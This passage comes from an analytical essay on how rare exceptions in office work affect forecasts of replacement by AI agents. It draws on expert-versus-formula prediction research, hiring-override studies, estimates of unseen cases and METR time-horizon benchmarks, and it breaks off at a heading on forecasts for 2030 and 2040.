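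These results count against practitioners' claim that outsiders underrate their work. People with experience in the job judged the examples representative and accepted most of the answers without knowing their source.

The curve is flatter than one would expect if problems arise as a task goes on. Graders accepted 68 percent of the model's answers on ten-minute tasks and 62 percent on tasks ten times as long. If problems arose at a steady rate and any one of them spoiled the answer, the second figure would be about 2 percent (0.68^10). In earlier tests by the evaluation group METR, mostly on software and research tasks, the curve was about four times as steep. Mertens and colleagues concluded that errors in workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to account for their flatter curve. They think the most likely explanation is that the two sets of tasks differ in kind.

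One difference is probably how many complications the examples contained. A 150-word scenario has room for about the same number whether the work behind it takes ten minutes or a week. Mertens and colleagues also required every example to include all the information needed to complete it. GPT-5 checked the examples and rewrote those that failed, up to ten times. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which GPT-5 could not produce enough valid examples, and discarded data from graders who felt they had too little context to judge the answers. These precautions were sensible for a fair test, but they also excluded cases in which a document is missing or nobody is sure what the problem is. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the design leaves out work that depends on opening files or going back and forth with other people.

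### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The staff judged the results by the standard they apply to one another's work. Because they also study AI, they knew both the job and the technology, a combination that Putka and colleagues found to be rare.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led, each averaging 65 percent of the available marks. A month later, in November, Epoch AI published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If the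 two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's score rose by about 17 points in a month.

Two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, though, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses have little to do with rare events, because researchers must decide what is worth saying on every project, even when nothing goes wrong. The test therefore supports the practitioners' view that the work is hard more than their view that it is full of surprises.

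This small test covers one unusual employer, whose staff may hold work to a higher standard than most offices do. An answer that earns 82 percent of the marks might need ten minutes of polishing, or its main conclusion might be wrong.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on complete projects that freelancers had already been paid to do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, 358 verified freelancers supplied the 240 projects, which were worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, video and data analysis, and Scale AI says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours.

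In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a test in which human evaluators compare AI's work on a project with a professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the evaluators judge AI's work to be at least as good. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 8.3 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the current figure is probably higher.

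These rates are far below MIT's. Mertens and colleagues' curve implies that 46 percent of answers to an 11.5-hour text task would match an average worker's, even though their models were older than Fable 5. But many of the freelance projects call for drawings, 3D models or video, which a language model handles less well than text, so exceptions can't account for the whole gap.

The freelance projects are also more clearly defined than most office work, because they come with a clear brief, a price and an agreed result. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this benchmark and two others and warned that even high scores would not imply that AI could do a digital job from start to finish, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

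The tasks in a benchmark called AA-Briefcase are somewhat less tidy. The testing firm Artificial Analysis built 91 tasks out of projects lasting several weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the best results but met every criterion on only 3 percent of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

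The 3 percent is partly a result of strict scoring. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has a 90 percent chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all 20 only about 12 percent of the time. A person who met 18 of the 20 might well keep their job. The tasks where no model reached half marks are better evidence that scattered information is hard for AI.

### Why a task is easier once someone has written it down

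The facilities manager's payroll was held up by six missing timesheets. To turn this task into a test question that meets MIT's requirements, GPT-5 would have to write a complete scenario. It could supply everyone's hours and ask for a summary, or describe the six gaps and ask for an email to the cleaning contractor. A language model would probably do well on either, but whoever wrote the scenario would already have done most of the manager's work. The manager had to notice that timesheets were missing, discover that the contractor had changed its software, find someone who could supply the hours, and decide whether to hold up everyone else's pay.

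Exposure raters know even less than graders about the manager's problem, because they see only the task statement. So a rater, a grader and a manager can all be right about payroll while disagreeing about what AI can do with it.

None of these studies gave the same model the same task in both its prepared and untidy forms, which would be the cleanest way to measure how much the preparation matters. Comparisons between the studies also mix in differences in subject, grading and the age of the models. Some of what AI lacks in the untidy version is access rather than ability. An agent that can read the manager's email and open the payroll system might notice the missing timesheets by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement already advertises clerical tasks such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. The company reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld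 2.0, a test of using a computer.

Even if AI continues to need a well-prepared task, an employer may not need everyone who now does the work. The typical task in Mertens and colleagues' data would take a person 2.75 hours. Suppose that someone spends half an hour writing it out and checking the answer, that AI succeeds 60 percent of the time, and that a person redoes the failures from the beginning. The average time per task is then

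0.5 + 0.4 × 2.75 = 1.6 hours

which saves about 40 percent. If writing out and checking the task took an hour and a half instead, the average would be 2.6 hours and there would be almost nothing to gain. Whether AI saves work on a task like this therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to find out what the task is, which none of the exposure scores record and which the people doing the job are well placed to estimate.

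## When experts' claimed exceptions were checked against outcomes

A practitioner who calls a case exceptional often means that the standard rule will go wrong on it. In some jobs, outsiders can check this prediction. If a manager hires an applicant who did badly on a test, for example, outsiders can later look up how long that person stayed. Researchers have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas well over a hundred times, and the experts have seldom been more accurate.

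### Every patient is different

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Clinicians at the time mostly made predictions by forming a view of each patient from tests, history and interviews. Many of them distrusted formulas, because statistics describe groups and every patient is different. A formula takes a few facts about the patient, weights each by how well it predicted the outcome in past cases, and adds them up.

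*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes Meehl's review of roughly 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, for outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. If the extra information had pointed to many real exceptions, the clinicians should have been more accurate.

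Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and tried both on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It gave the same answer to the same profile every time, while clinicians sometimes departed from their usual way of weighing the scores, which made their judgements less accurate on balance. The clinicians saw only the profiles, so the experiment did not test exceptions based on facts that the formula lacked.

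### The professor with a broken leg

Meehl agreed that some facts should override a formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, academic field and personality to calculate a 90 percent chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor says the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick to the 90 percent estimate. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare in its data to matter.

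A broken leg is a good reason to overrule a formula's prediction that someone will go out for the evening, because anyone can verify the injury and it will almost certainly keep the person home. Experts' reasons for overruling a formula are often much weaker. A manager who hires a low-scoring applicant because they seem enthusiastic is relying on an impression, and probably doesn't know how much longer enthusiastic people stay in the job.

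Experts who overrule a formula too often can do worse than the formula alone, even if they catch every real exception. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people and gets 700 right. In 20 of the 300 it gets wrong, the person has a broken leg, which the formula doesn't account for. An expert who overrules the formula in only those 20 cases will get 720 right. But suppose the expert also sees something special in 180 other people who are in fact typical. The formula is right about 71 percent of them, so overruling it turns about 129 right answers into wrong ones and only 51 wrong answers into right ones. The expert ends up with 642 right. In this example, overruling the formula for about 47 typical people is enough to cancel the gain from the 20 broken legs.

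Experts get little warning that an exception they claim is mistaken, because it feels just like a real one. Kahneman and Klein write that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, whatever its quality. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate.

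### The score after 136 studies

Meehl's 20 studies were a small sample. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average than clinicians. Kahneman and Klein count 63 studies in which the mechanical method did better, 65 with no real difference, and 8 in which the clinicians did better. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent.

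The formulas were much better than the clinicians at predicting college grades, suicide attempts, job turnover and the presence of throat infections, among other things. The clinicians tied with the formulas in nearly half of the studies, so they were not incompetent. But a tie counts against the claim that each case needs an expert's individual attention, and a formula is cheaper.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

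*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely reactions to situations at work. An algorithm based on earlier workers' answers and later performance rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

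Hoffman and colleagues judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare similar hires with and without it. After allowing for differences between locations and dates, they found that the test lengthened workers' stays by just over 25 percent.

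Hoffman and colleagues also examined whether managers improved on the test when they went against it. They counted an "exception" each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. "Override" is a better word here because these are managers' decisions, not events like a fault or a missing document. They divided the number of overrides by the largest number possible in that pool. Suppose four greens and four yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Hiring the yellow applicant over the three remaining greens counts as three overrides. Hiring two yellows would have counted as eight, so the manager's rate is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. The average rate was 22 percent.

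Managers who overrode the hiring test more often had hires who left sooner. Across 445 managers, an override rate one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, went with stays that were 6 to 7 percent shorter, after allowing for differences in location and in the mix of applicants. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something it had missed, they should have ended up with better hires.

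Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 percent longer than the red did, and greens about 14 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign in them that managers had accepted shorter stays to get faster workers.

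The study was not an experiment. It also lacked data on job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down offers would look like one who had ignored the test. But the pattern held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. In their main comparison, managers who often overrode the test did worse than those who rarely did, which doesn't prove that banning overrides would be best.

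Experts sometimes override a model for reasons that have little to do with the case. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes research on decisions about which products shops should stock. Managers overruled a model about equally often for company-owned and independent shops, but only 7 percent of the overrides for company-owned shops removed a product the model had recommended, compared with 37 percent for independent shops. Those removals were in line with what the independent owners wanted, and many of the products would probably have sold.

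### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein wrote their paper to find out where they disagreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of judgement, and Klein had spent his studying experts who were good at their work, such as fire crew commanders. They ended up agreeing that skilled intuition requires a situation with reliable cues to what will happen and an expert who has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

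Nurses in newborn intensive care units seem to meet both conditions. Researchers found that they could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Detailed interviews about particular babies revealed cues, some of which were not in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it. The hiring managers probably fail the second, because they generally did not supervise the people they hired and so had few chances to learn from their mistakes.

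Kahneman and Klein also conclude that the studies in Meehl's tradition mostly involve outcomes that are very hard to predict. The formulas were often wrong too, but they did better than the experts because they applied weak cues consistently. This limits what the studies prove about experts in general, but they still weaken the case for practitioners' judgment in such jobs. Predicting which borrowers will default is similarly hard, and algorithms have largely replaced loan officers for this task. Kahneman and Klein consider this an unequivocal improvement because decisions are faster, fairer and cheaper.

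Skill in one part of a job does not guarantee skill in the rest. An auditor may be an expert on unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. A practitioner may therefore be right about one kind of exception and wrong about another while feeling equally sure of both.

### Judges, doctors and computer advice

How often people overrule a computer is weak evidence of who is right. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of automatic medication warnings. The paper argues that these overrides are a valuable record of what clinicians know about their patients. But they could equally reflect useless warnings or tired clinicians, and only the patients' outcomes could show which explanation is right.

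Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used outcome data to study judges in one American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to deal with the missing outcomes. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

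The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues suggest that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to dramatic events. Finding real exceptions therefore seems possible but uncommon. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that the sample had only 62 judges, so the successful tenth was about six people.

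In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians planned treatment for 200 written cases, then could revise their plans after seeing an AI system's recommendations. The share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5 to 70.0 percent. Revision raised the rating for 25.5 percent of the plans and lowered it for 3.0 percent.

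The physicians kept their original plan in 22.1 percent of ordinary clinic cases, 13.5 percent of emergency and general hospital cases, and 7.5 percent of specialist cases. They were less willing to change their plans where they had more practice, which is sensible by Kahneman and Klein's conditions. But the researchers scored plans against guidelines, not patient outcomes. A physician who departed from a guideline for a good reason would have lost marks, so the study could not have detected a justified exception.

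### Predicting an outcome and repairing a fault

Most of these studies compare an expert's and a formula's answers to the same question about a case that someone else has already put together. The facilities manager with the missing timesheets had to discover a problem and fix it. Meehl's comparisons did not test this sort of work, so the formulas' better results don't show whether a person or a formula would do it better.

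People often did some of this work even when the formula was more accurate. In an early study of which patients would benefit from shock therapy, the formula predicted clearly better than the psychiatric staff, but the "facts" it used included the staff's own impressions of the patients. A formula could have replaced the final judgement in that hospital, but someone would still have had to observe the patients.

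Kahneman and Klein also think that experts are skilled at recognising when a situation breaks a familiar pattern, but not at judging whether their own intuitions are sound. If so, a practitioner who says "something is wrong here" deserves more trust than one who says "I know how this will turn out".

A technical glitch at a child-welfare hotline gave call workers wrong risk scores for some families. Researchers used the glitch to test whether workers corrected the computer when it was wrong, according to the abstract reproduced by the podcast Talking Machines. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. It also cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were worst,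 so employers can't always count on people to catch a machine's mistakes.

Repair work usually provides better feedback than hiring. An engineer who restarts a server soon sees whether it recovers, and learns from the result. But even skilled people have had no practice with very rare faults. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Airline crews face a similar problem in an emergency their training didn't cover. A practitioner's judgement is therefore probably most reliable on exceptions that recur every few weeks. A company is also most likely to have enough records of these exceptions to train a machine.

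Repair work also involves predictions, and Meehl's findings should apply to them. An on-call engineer must judge whether an incident is the same as last month's, and a payroll manager must judge whether a late timesheet will arrive by noon. Employers could test these judgements much as Hoffman and colleagues tested the hiring managers. For example, they could record each time an engineer ignores a troubleshooting guide and compare the recovery time with similar incidents where the engineer followed it. Microsoft's comparison of incidents with and without a guide comes close, but it groups engineers who ignored a guide with those who had none.

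## How rare cases change forecasts of replacement by AI agents

Suppose an employer runs such a test and it confirms the practitioners' view that the exceptions are real and a machine fails on them. A forecaster still needs to know how many hours the exceptions take, not just how many there are, because employers save money by cutting hours.

### Five percent of cases, a third of the hours

An office that handles 1,000 cases a month might have 950 ordinary ones that take 6 minutes each and 50 exceptions that take an hour each. The ordinary cases would take 95 hours and the exceptions 50, so exceptions would make up 5 percent of the cases but 34 percent of the hours.

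If an AI agent learns to handle every ordinary case, the exceptions alone would still keep seven people on a team of twenty busy. Someone who has heard only that 95 percent of cases are ordinary might expect the team to shrink to one. Seven people would be enough only if the agent recognised every exception and passed it on. If it cannot tell which cases are exceptions, a person has to check every case. At a minute per case, checking takes almost 17 hours, so 67 of the 145 hours of work remain, which is 46 percent of the labour, or about nine people.

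In general, the share of the labour that remains is

(pE + c) / ((1 − p)t + pE)

where p is the share of cases that are exceptions, E is the length of an exception, t is the length of an ordinary case and c is the time it takes to check a case. The table shows what happens to the 46 percent when one of these numbers changes and the others stay the same.

| Quantity | Starting value | Labour remaining if it halves | Labour remaining if it doubles |
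|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an ordinary case | 6 minutes | 68% | 28% |
| Share of cases that are exceptions | 5% | 34% | 61% |
| Length of an exception | 60 minutes | 35% | 60% |
| Time to check a case | 1 minute | 40% | 57% |

The length of an ordinary case matters most. If people deal with ordinary cases in 3 minutes, the agent can save little time. Most employers can look up that number, but checking time is much harder to know in advance and could vary widely. If the agent flagged every exception by itself, checking would take no time, and 34 percent of the labour would remain. If a check took 5.7 minutes, nearly as long as handling an ordinary case, the agent would save nothing.

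An employer could skip the checks and rely on the agent to flag exceptions. Suppose it catches 40 of the 50 exceptions and the other ten go wrong. Handling the 40 takes 40 hours, compared with 67 hours when a person checks everything. The saving disappears if each missed exception takes more than 2 hours 40 minutes to correct. Correcting a wrong payslip probably takes less time than that, while dealing with a payment to a fraudster probably takes much more.

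The agent should also get better at the exceptions. On the office tasks that workers graded for MIT, the failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the share of exceptions that defeats the agent halved every two and a half years, and people went on checking every case, the remaining labour would fall from 46 percent to 29 percent after two and a half years and 20 percent after five. By then checking would take more hours than handling the exceptions. On these assumptions, a forecaster who overlooked the exceptions would predict replacement some years too early. The delay could be longer, because the MIT tasks came with all the necessary information and exceptions often don't.

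Hours are also the wrong measure for forecasting replacement when an exception can't wait. Malfunctions take up little of pilots' flying time, but pilots still have to be on board when something breaks. In an office, a difficult case can usually wait a few hours.

### Estimating trouble that nobody has seen yet

An agent that learns from past cases should cope better with a kind of trouble it has met before. The office's log can give an estimate of how often a new kind will turn up, even though no new kind is in it. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, with whom Good had worked on codebreaking during the war. The Good–Turing rule is

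chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

where N is the number of cases in the log and n₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. If the office has logged 500 exceptions and 60 kinds appear once, the chance is about 60/500, or 12 percent.

The last case to arrive was new only if no other case in the log was of the same kind. Exactly 60 of the 500 cases meet that condition, so if each case is equally likely to have come last, the chance that the last one was new is 60 in 500. The chance that the next one will be new should be about the same.

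The office should therefore expect about six of next month's 50 exceptions to be new. If they take an hour each, they fill 4 percent of the 145 hours. An agent that could handle every kind of exception after one encounter, and recognized new ones, would leave people only that 4 percent. But new exceptions probably take longer than familiar ones. If the six took four hours each, and the familiar ones took enough less time to keep the total at 145 hours, the six would fill 17 percent.

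Among the Microsoft email service's 653 incidents, 163 causes were new. Some of those causes came back later, so fewer than 163 appeared exactly once. If the rule's assumptions held, the chance that the next incident would have a new cause was therefore below 25 percent.

The rule assumes that cases arrive independently from a mix that doesn't change, but real logs break this assumption. When one unrepaired fault causes 22 incidents in a week, N grows and n₁ doesn't, so the estimate is too low. It is also too low after the office changes its software, because new software fails in new ways. The estimate is too high when careless clerks log the same problem under different names, because one kind seen twice becomes two kinds seen once. Finer categories also raise the estimate, so people on either side of the argument can sort the log to suit themselves.

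Chance adds to the uncertainty in the 12 percent estimate. If another 25 kinds had appeared exactly twice, a standard 95 percent interval would run from about 8 to 16 percent. The rule estimates how often new trouble will arise, but not how bad it will be.

A different rule, the rule of three, helps when a log contains no failures. Suppose the office tries out the agent for a month and it makes no mistakes in 1,000 cases. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of n clean cases in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n. So after n cases without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3 percent for this agent.

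The agent handled all 1,000 cases without a failure, which puts the upper limit on its overall failure rate at 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But only 50 of the cases were exceptions, so the limit for exceptions is about 6 percent. Only about six were of a new kind, and an agent that failed on 39 percent of such cases would still have one chance in twenty of handling all six correctly. To show that the agent fails on fewer than one exception in 10,000, the office would need 30,000 exceptions without a failure, which would take fifty years at 50 a month.

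The rule of three also assumes that each case has the same chance of going wrong, that someone notices every failure, and that future cases resemble those in the trial. The last assumption fails if the trial takes place in a well-run branch, as it did when self-driving cars were tested on quiet suburban roads. It also fails when the model is updated, because the clean record belongs to the old version. Companies now replace their models every few months, so few agents will have a long record by the time an employer has to decide about them. The new version will usually be better, but an employer can't tell from the log whether it is better on the rare cases.

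### Why the work left over can gain value

Some economists expect a worker who keeps only the difficult part of a job to become more valuable. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the argument with a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They adapted a 1993 theory by Michael Kremer, who named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job the tasks depend on one another, so one bad step can ruin the result. The model therefore multiplies the quality of the tasks instead of adding them up:

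Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Y is the worker's output and each q is the quality of one of the n tasks. The quality of a task is a × (hours spent on it), where a is the worker's productivity. A worker with h hours does best by dividing them equally among the tasks.

Suppose a job has four tasks and the worker spends two hours on each, which gives each a quality of 1. Output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The firm then automates two of the tasks, and the machine also achieves a quality of 1. The worker can now spend four hours on each of the other two, which doubles their quality, and output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The essay calls this the "focus effect". It is strong enough here that a machine half as good as the worker would leave output unchanged, since ½ × ½ × 2 × 2 = 1. In general, automating k of the n tasks raises output if the machine's quality is above

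(ah/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

where ah/n is the worker's quality on each task before automation.

If this is how the facilities manager's job works, an agent that runs ordinary payroll makes the manager more productive, and the manager's pay should normally go up. The size of the effect depends on the assumption that doubling the hours doubles the quality of the work. That may be roughly true of advising a client, but it can't be true of finding six missing timesheets, since nobody gains from finding them twice as well. For many exceptions, the freed time is therefore worth less than the model predicts, and the employer may prefer to stop paying for it.

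The essay also gives the main reply, that more productive workers may mean fewer workers. In its example, a firm has ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten a day and customers buy about as many as before, nine workers lose their jobs. If the lower price attracts enough new customers, the firm hires more workers instead.

In the office with 1,000 cases, each case now needs 46 percent of the labour it used to, so the office would have to handle about 2.2 times as many cases to keep everyone employed. Economists measure how demand responds to price by its elasticity, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price per case falls by the same proportion as the labour, then with an elasticity of 0.5 the office would handle 47 percent more cases but need only 68 percent of the original hours. With an elasticity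 of 2, it would need more than twice the original hours. The elasticity for payroll processing must be near the low end of this range, because no firm pays its staff more often just because payroll has become cheaper to process.

Wages and employment can move in opposite directions. Robot supervisors in German car plants have skilled and varied work, but the plants need fewer people than before.

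The essay also considers why a firm would automate a task. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one task saves the whole wage if the job consists of that task alone, but still has to employ someone if 19 other tasks remain. The essay concludes that people should worry more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who do seven or eight different things. It says that other people do the loading and logistics, an outsider's description that many truckers would dispute. The conclusion may still hold despite this mistake, since depot staff could take over most of those duties.

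A reader commenting on *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* warns that if firms gain little until they can automate the last of a job's 20 tasks, they may wait until somebody else has worked out how to do the other 19, and then replace the job all at once. The workers' value would rise until shortly before the job disappeared. A forecaster who took rising pay as proof that the exceptions were protecting these workers would be badly wrong.

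### Why missed variety may not slow replacement

Agents can handle many exceptions that nobody wrote rules for, as Waymo's cars did with reckless drivers and a coding agent did with unfamiliar server failures. Ajeya Cotra of METR points out that agents have completed software projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser. She admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she had been too cautious about what agents could do. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

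None of these projects had a procedure to follow, but each had a way to check the result. A proof checker can verify a proof, and anyone can see whether a browser displays a page. The evidence on work without such a check is less favourable to agents. METR has added tasks of this kind to its tests, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a press account of the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

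So practitioners may be wrong to emphasise novelty. An agent can probably handle a chiller fault that nobody has seen before if it can read the temperature and keep trying things. It may have more trouble with a question that comes up every month, such as whether to pay the cleaners on last month's hours when their timesheets are missing, because several answers are defensible and the payroll system won't show which was best.

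Employers can also get around the exceptions by redesigning the work, which doesn't require better agents. Epoch AI criticises most methods of predicting automation for leaving this out, because they rate tasks as people do them now. Some warehouses abroad, designed for machines from the beginning, already run around the clock with hardly any staff. A robot that would struggle in an ordinary warehouse can do well in one of these.

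The payroll office could adopt a timesheet form that rejects incomplete entries and a contract that withholds payment from suppliers until they submit the form. If this eliminated half the exceptions, the remaining labour would fall from 46 to 29 percent of the original, the same as if the agent had learned to solve half of them. Some of that saving would not be real, because a clerk at the cleaning contractor may now spend the morning chasing the timesheets. A forecast that covers only the payroll office would therefore overstate how much work had disappeared.

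Employers can also send the exceptions to specialists. Suppose a company has twenty such offices, each with 50 hours of exceptions a month. That is less than a third of a full-time job, but if somebody has to be in each office, the company employs twenty people. A shared team would have 1,000 hours of work a month, enough for six or seven people, or perhaps eight to allow for busy days. Airlines did something similar when they gave the flight engineer's work to the two pilots and a computer.

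Sharing specialists across offices also means that they see rare cases more often. A problem that comes up once every two years in one office comes up ten times a year across twenty. The specialists get practice and build up records that an agent can learn from. But they lose local knowledge, such as which contractor always sends its timesheets late. They can also be overwhelmed if every office has trouble at once, as Waymo's remote workers were when the power went out in San Francisco.

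The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the jobs of the future to be radically different from today's. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Companies have to rewrite contracts, replace software and retrain staff, which takes time, and many will put it off until a competitor has done it.

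### What a time horizon measures

Forecasters often judge agents by their time horizon, a measure METR developed and describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert would take to do each task in a collection, mostly of software tasks. It then has an agent attempt the tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success, and the 80 percent horizon is defined the same way.

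A 50 percent horizon of 12 hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that take an expert about 12 hours. The agent itself may finish in minutes. The figure doesn't mean that the agent can do half of any job that takes a person 12 hours.

The 80 percent horizon is usually much shorter. For GPT-5, METR's two figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported. METR's curve can be written as

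P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where P is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the 50 percent horizon and s is the steepness. GPT-5's two figures imply a steepness of about 0.8. On this curve, the agent would succeed on about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and it would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person half a minute.

The half-minute figure is only a rough guide, because the real relationship doesn't follow the curve that closely. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

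The longest horizons are the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could already do nearly all the tasks in the collection. In November METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

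Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people affect its time horizons much more than they affect the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for such errors. If METR's figures were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

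Neither percentage is much help with rare cases. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, and 4 reliably. Occasional success is enough for an employer who can check the result quickly and run the agent again, but one who can't will care only about the four tasks it solved reliably. Even 80 percent is a low standard for an agent working alone on a job with several steps that all have to go right.

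METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available in September, the benchmark method gave 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes.

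Naam had to convert scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons, and the conversion could be wrong. Critics have also suggested that some of the tasks people gave to agents at work were impossible. If so, a person would have failed too, and the internal horizons would be too short. But it would take a very large error to explain a 33-fold gap. Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks with clear answers, because a computer has to mark them.

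An average can also hide large differences within one job. OpenAI published figures on its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the complex coding tasks in inference, which means running finished models. A researcher who mostly watches training runs and one who mostly writes inference code would give very different accounts of how close AI is to doing their job.

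### Forecasts for 2030 and 2040

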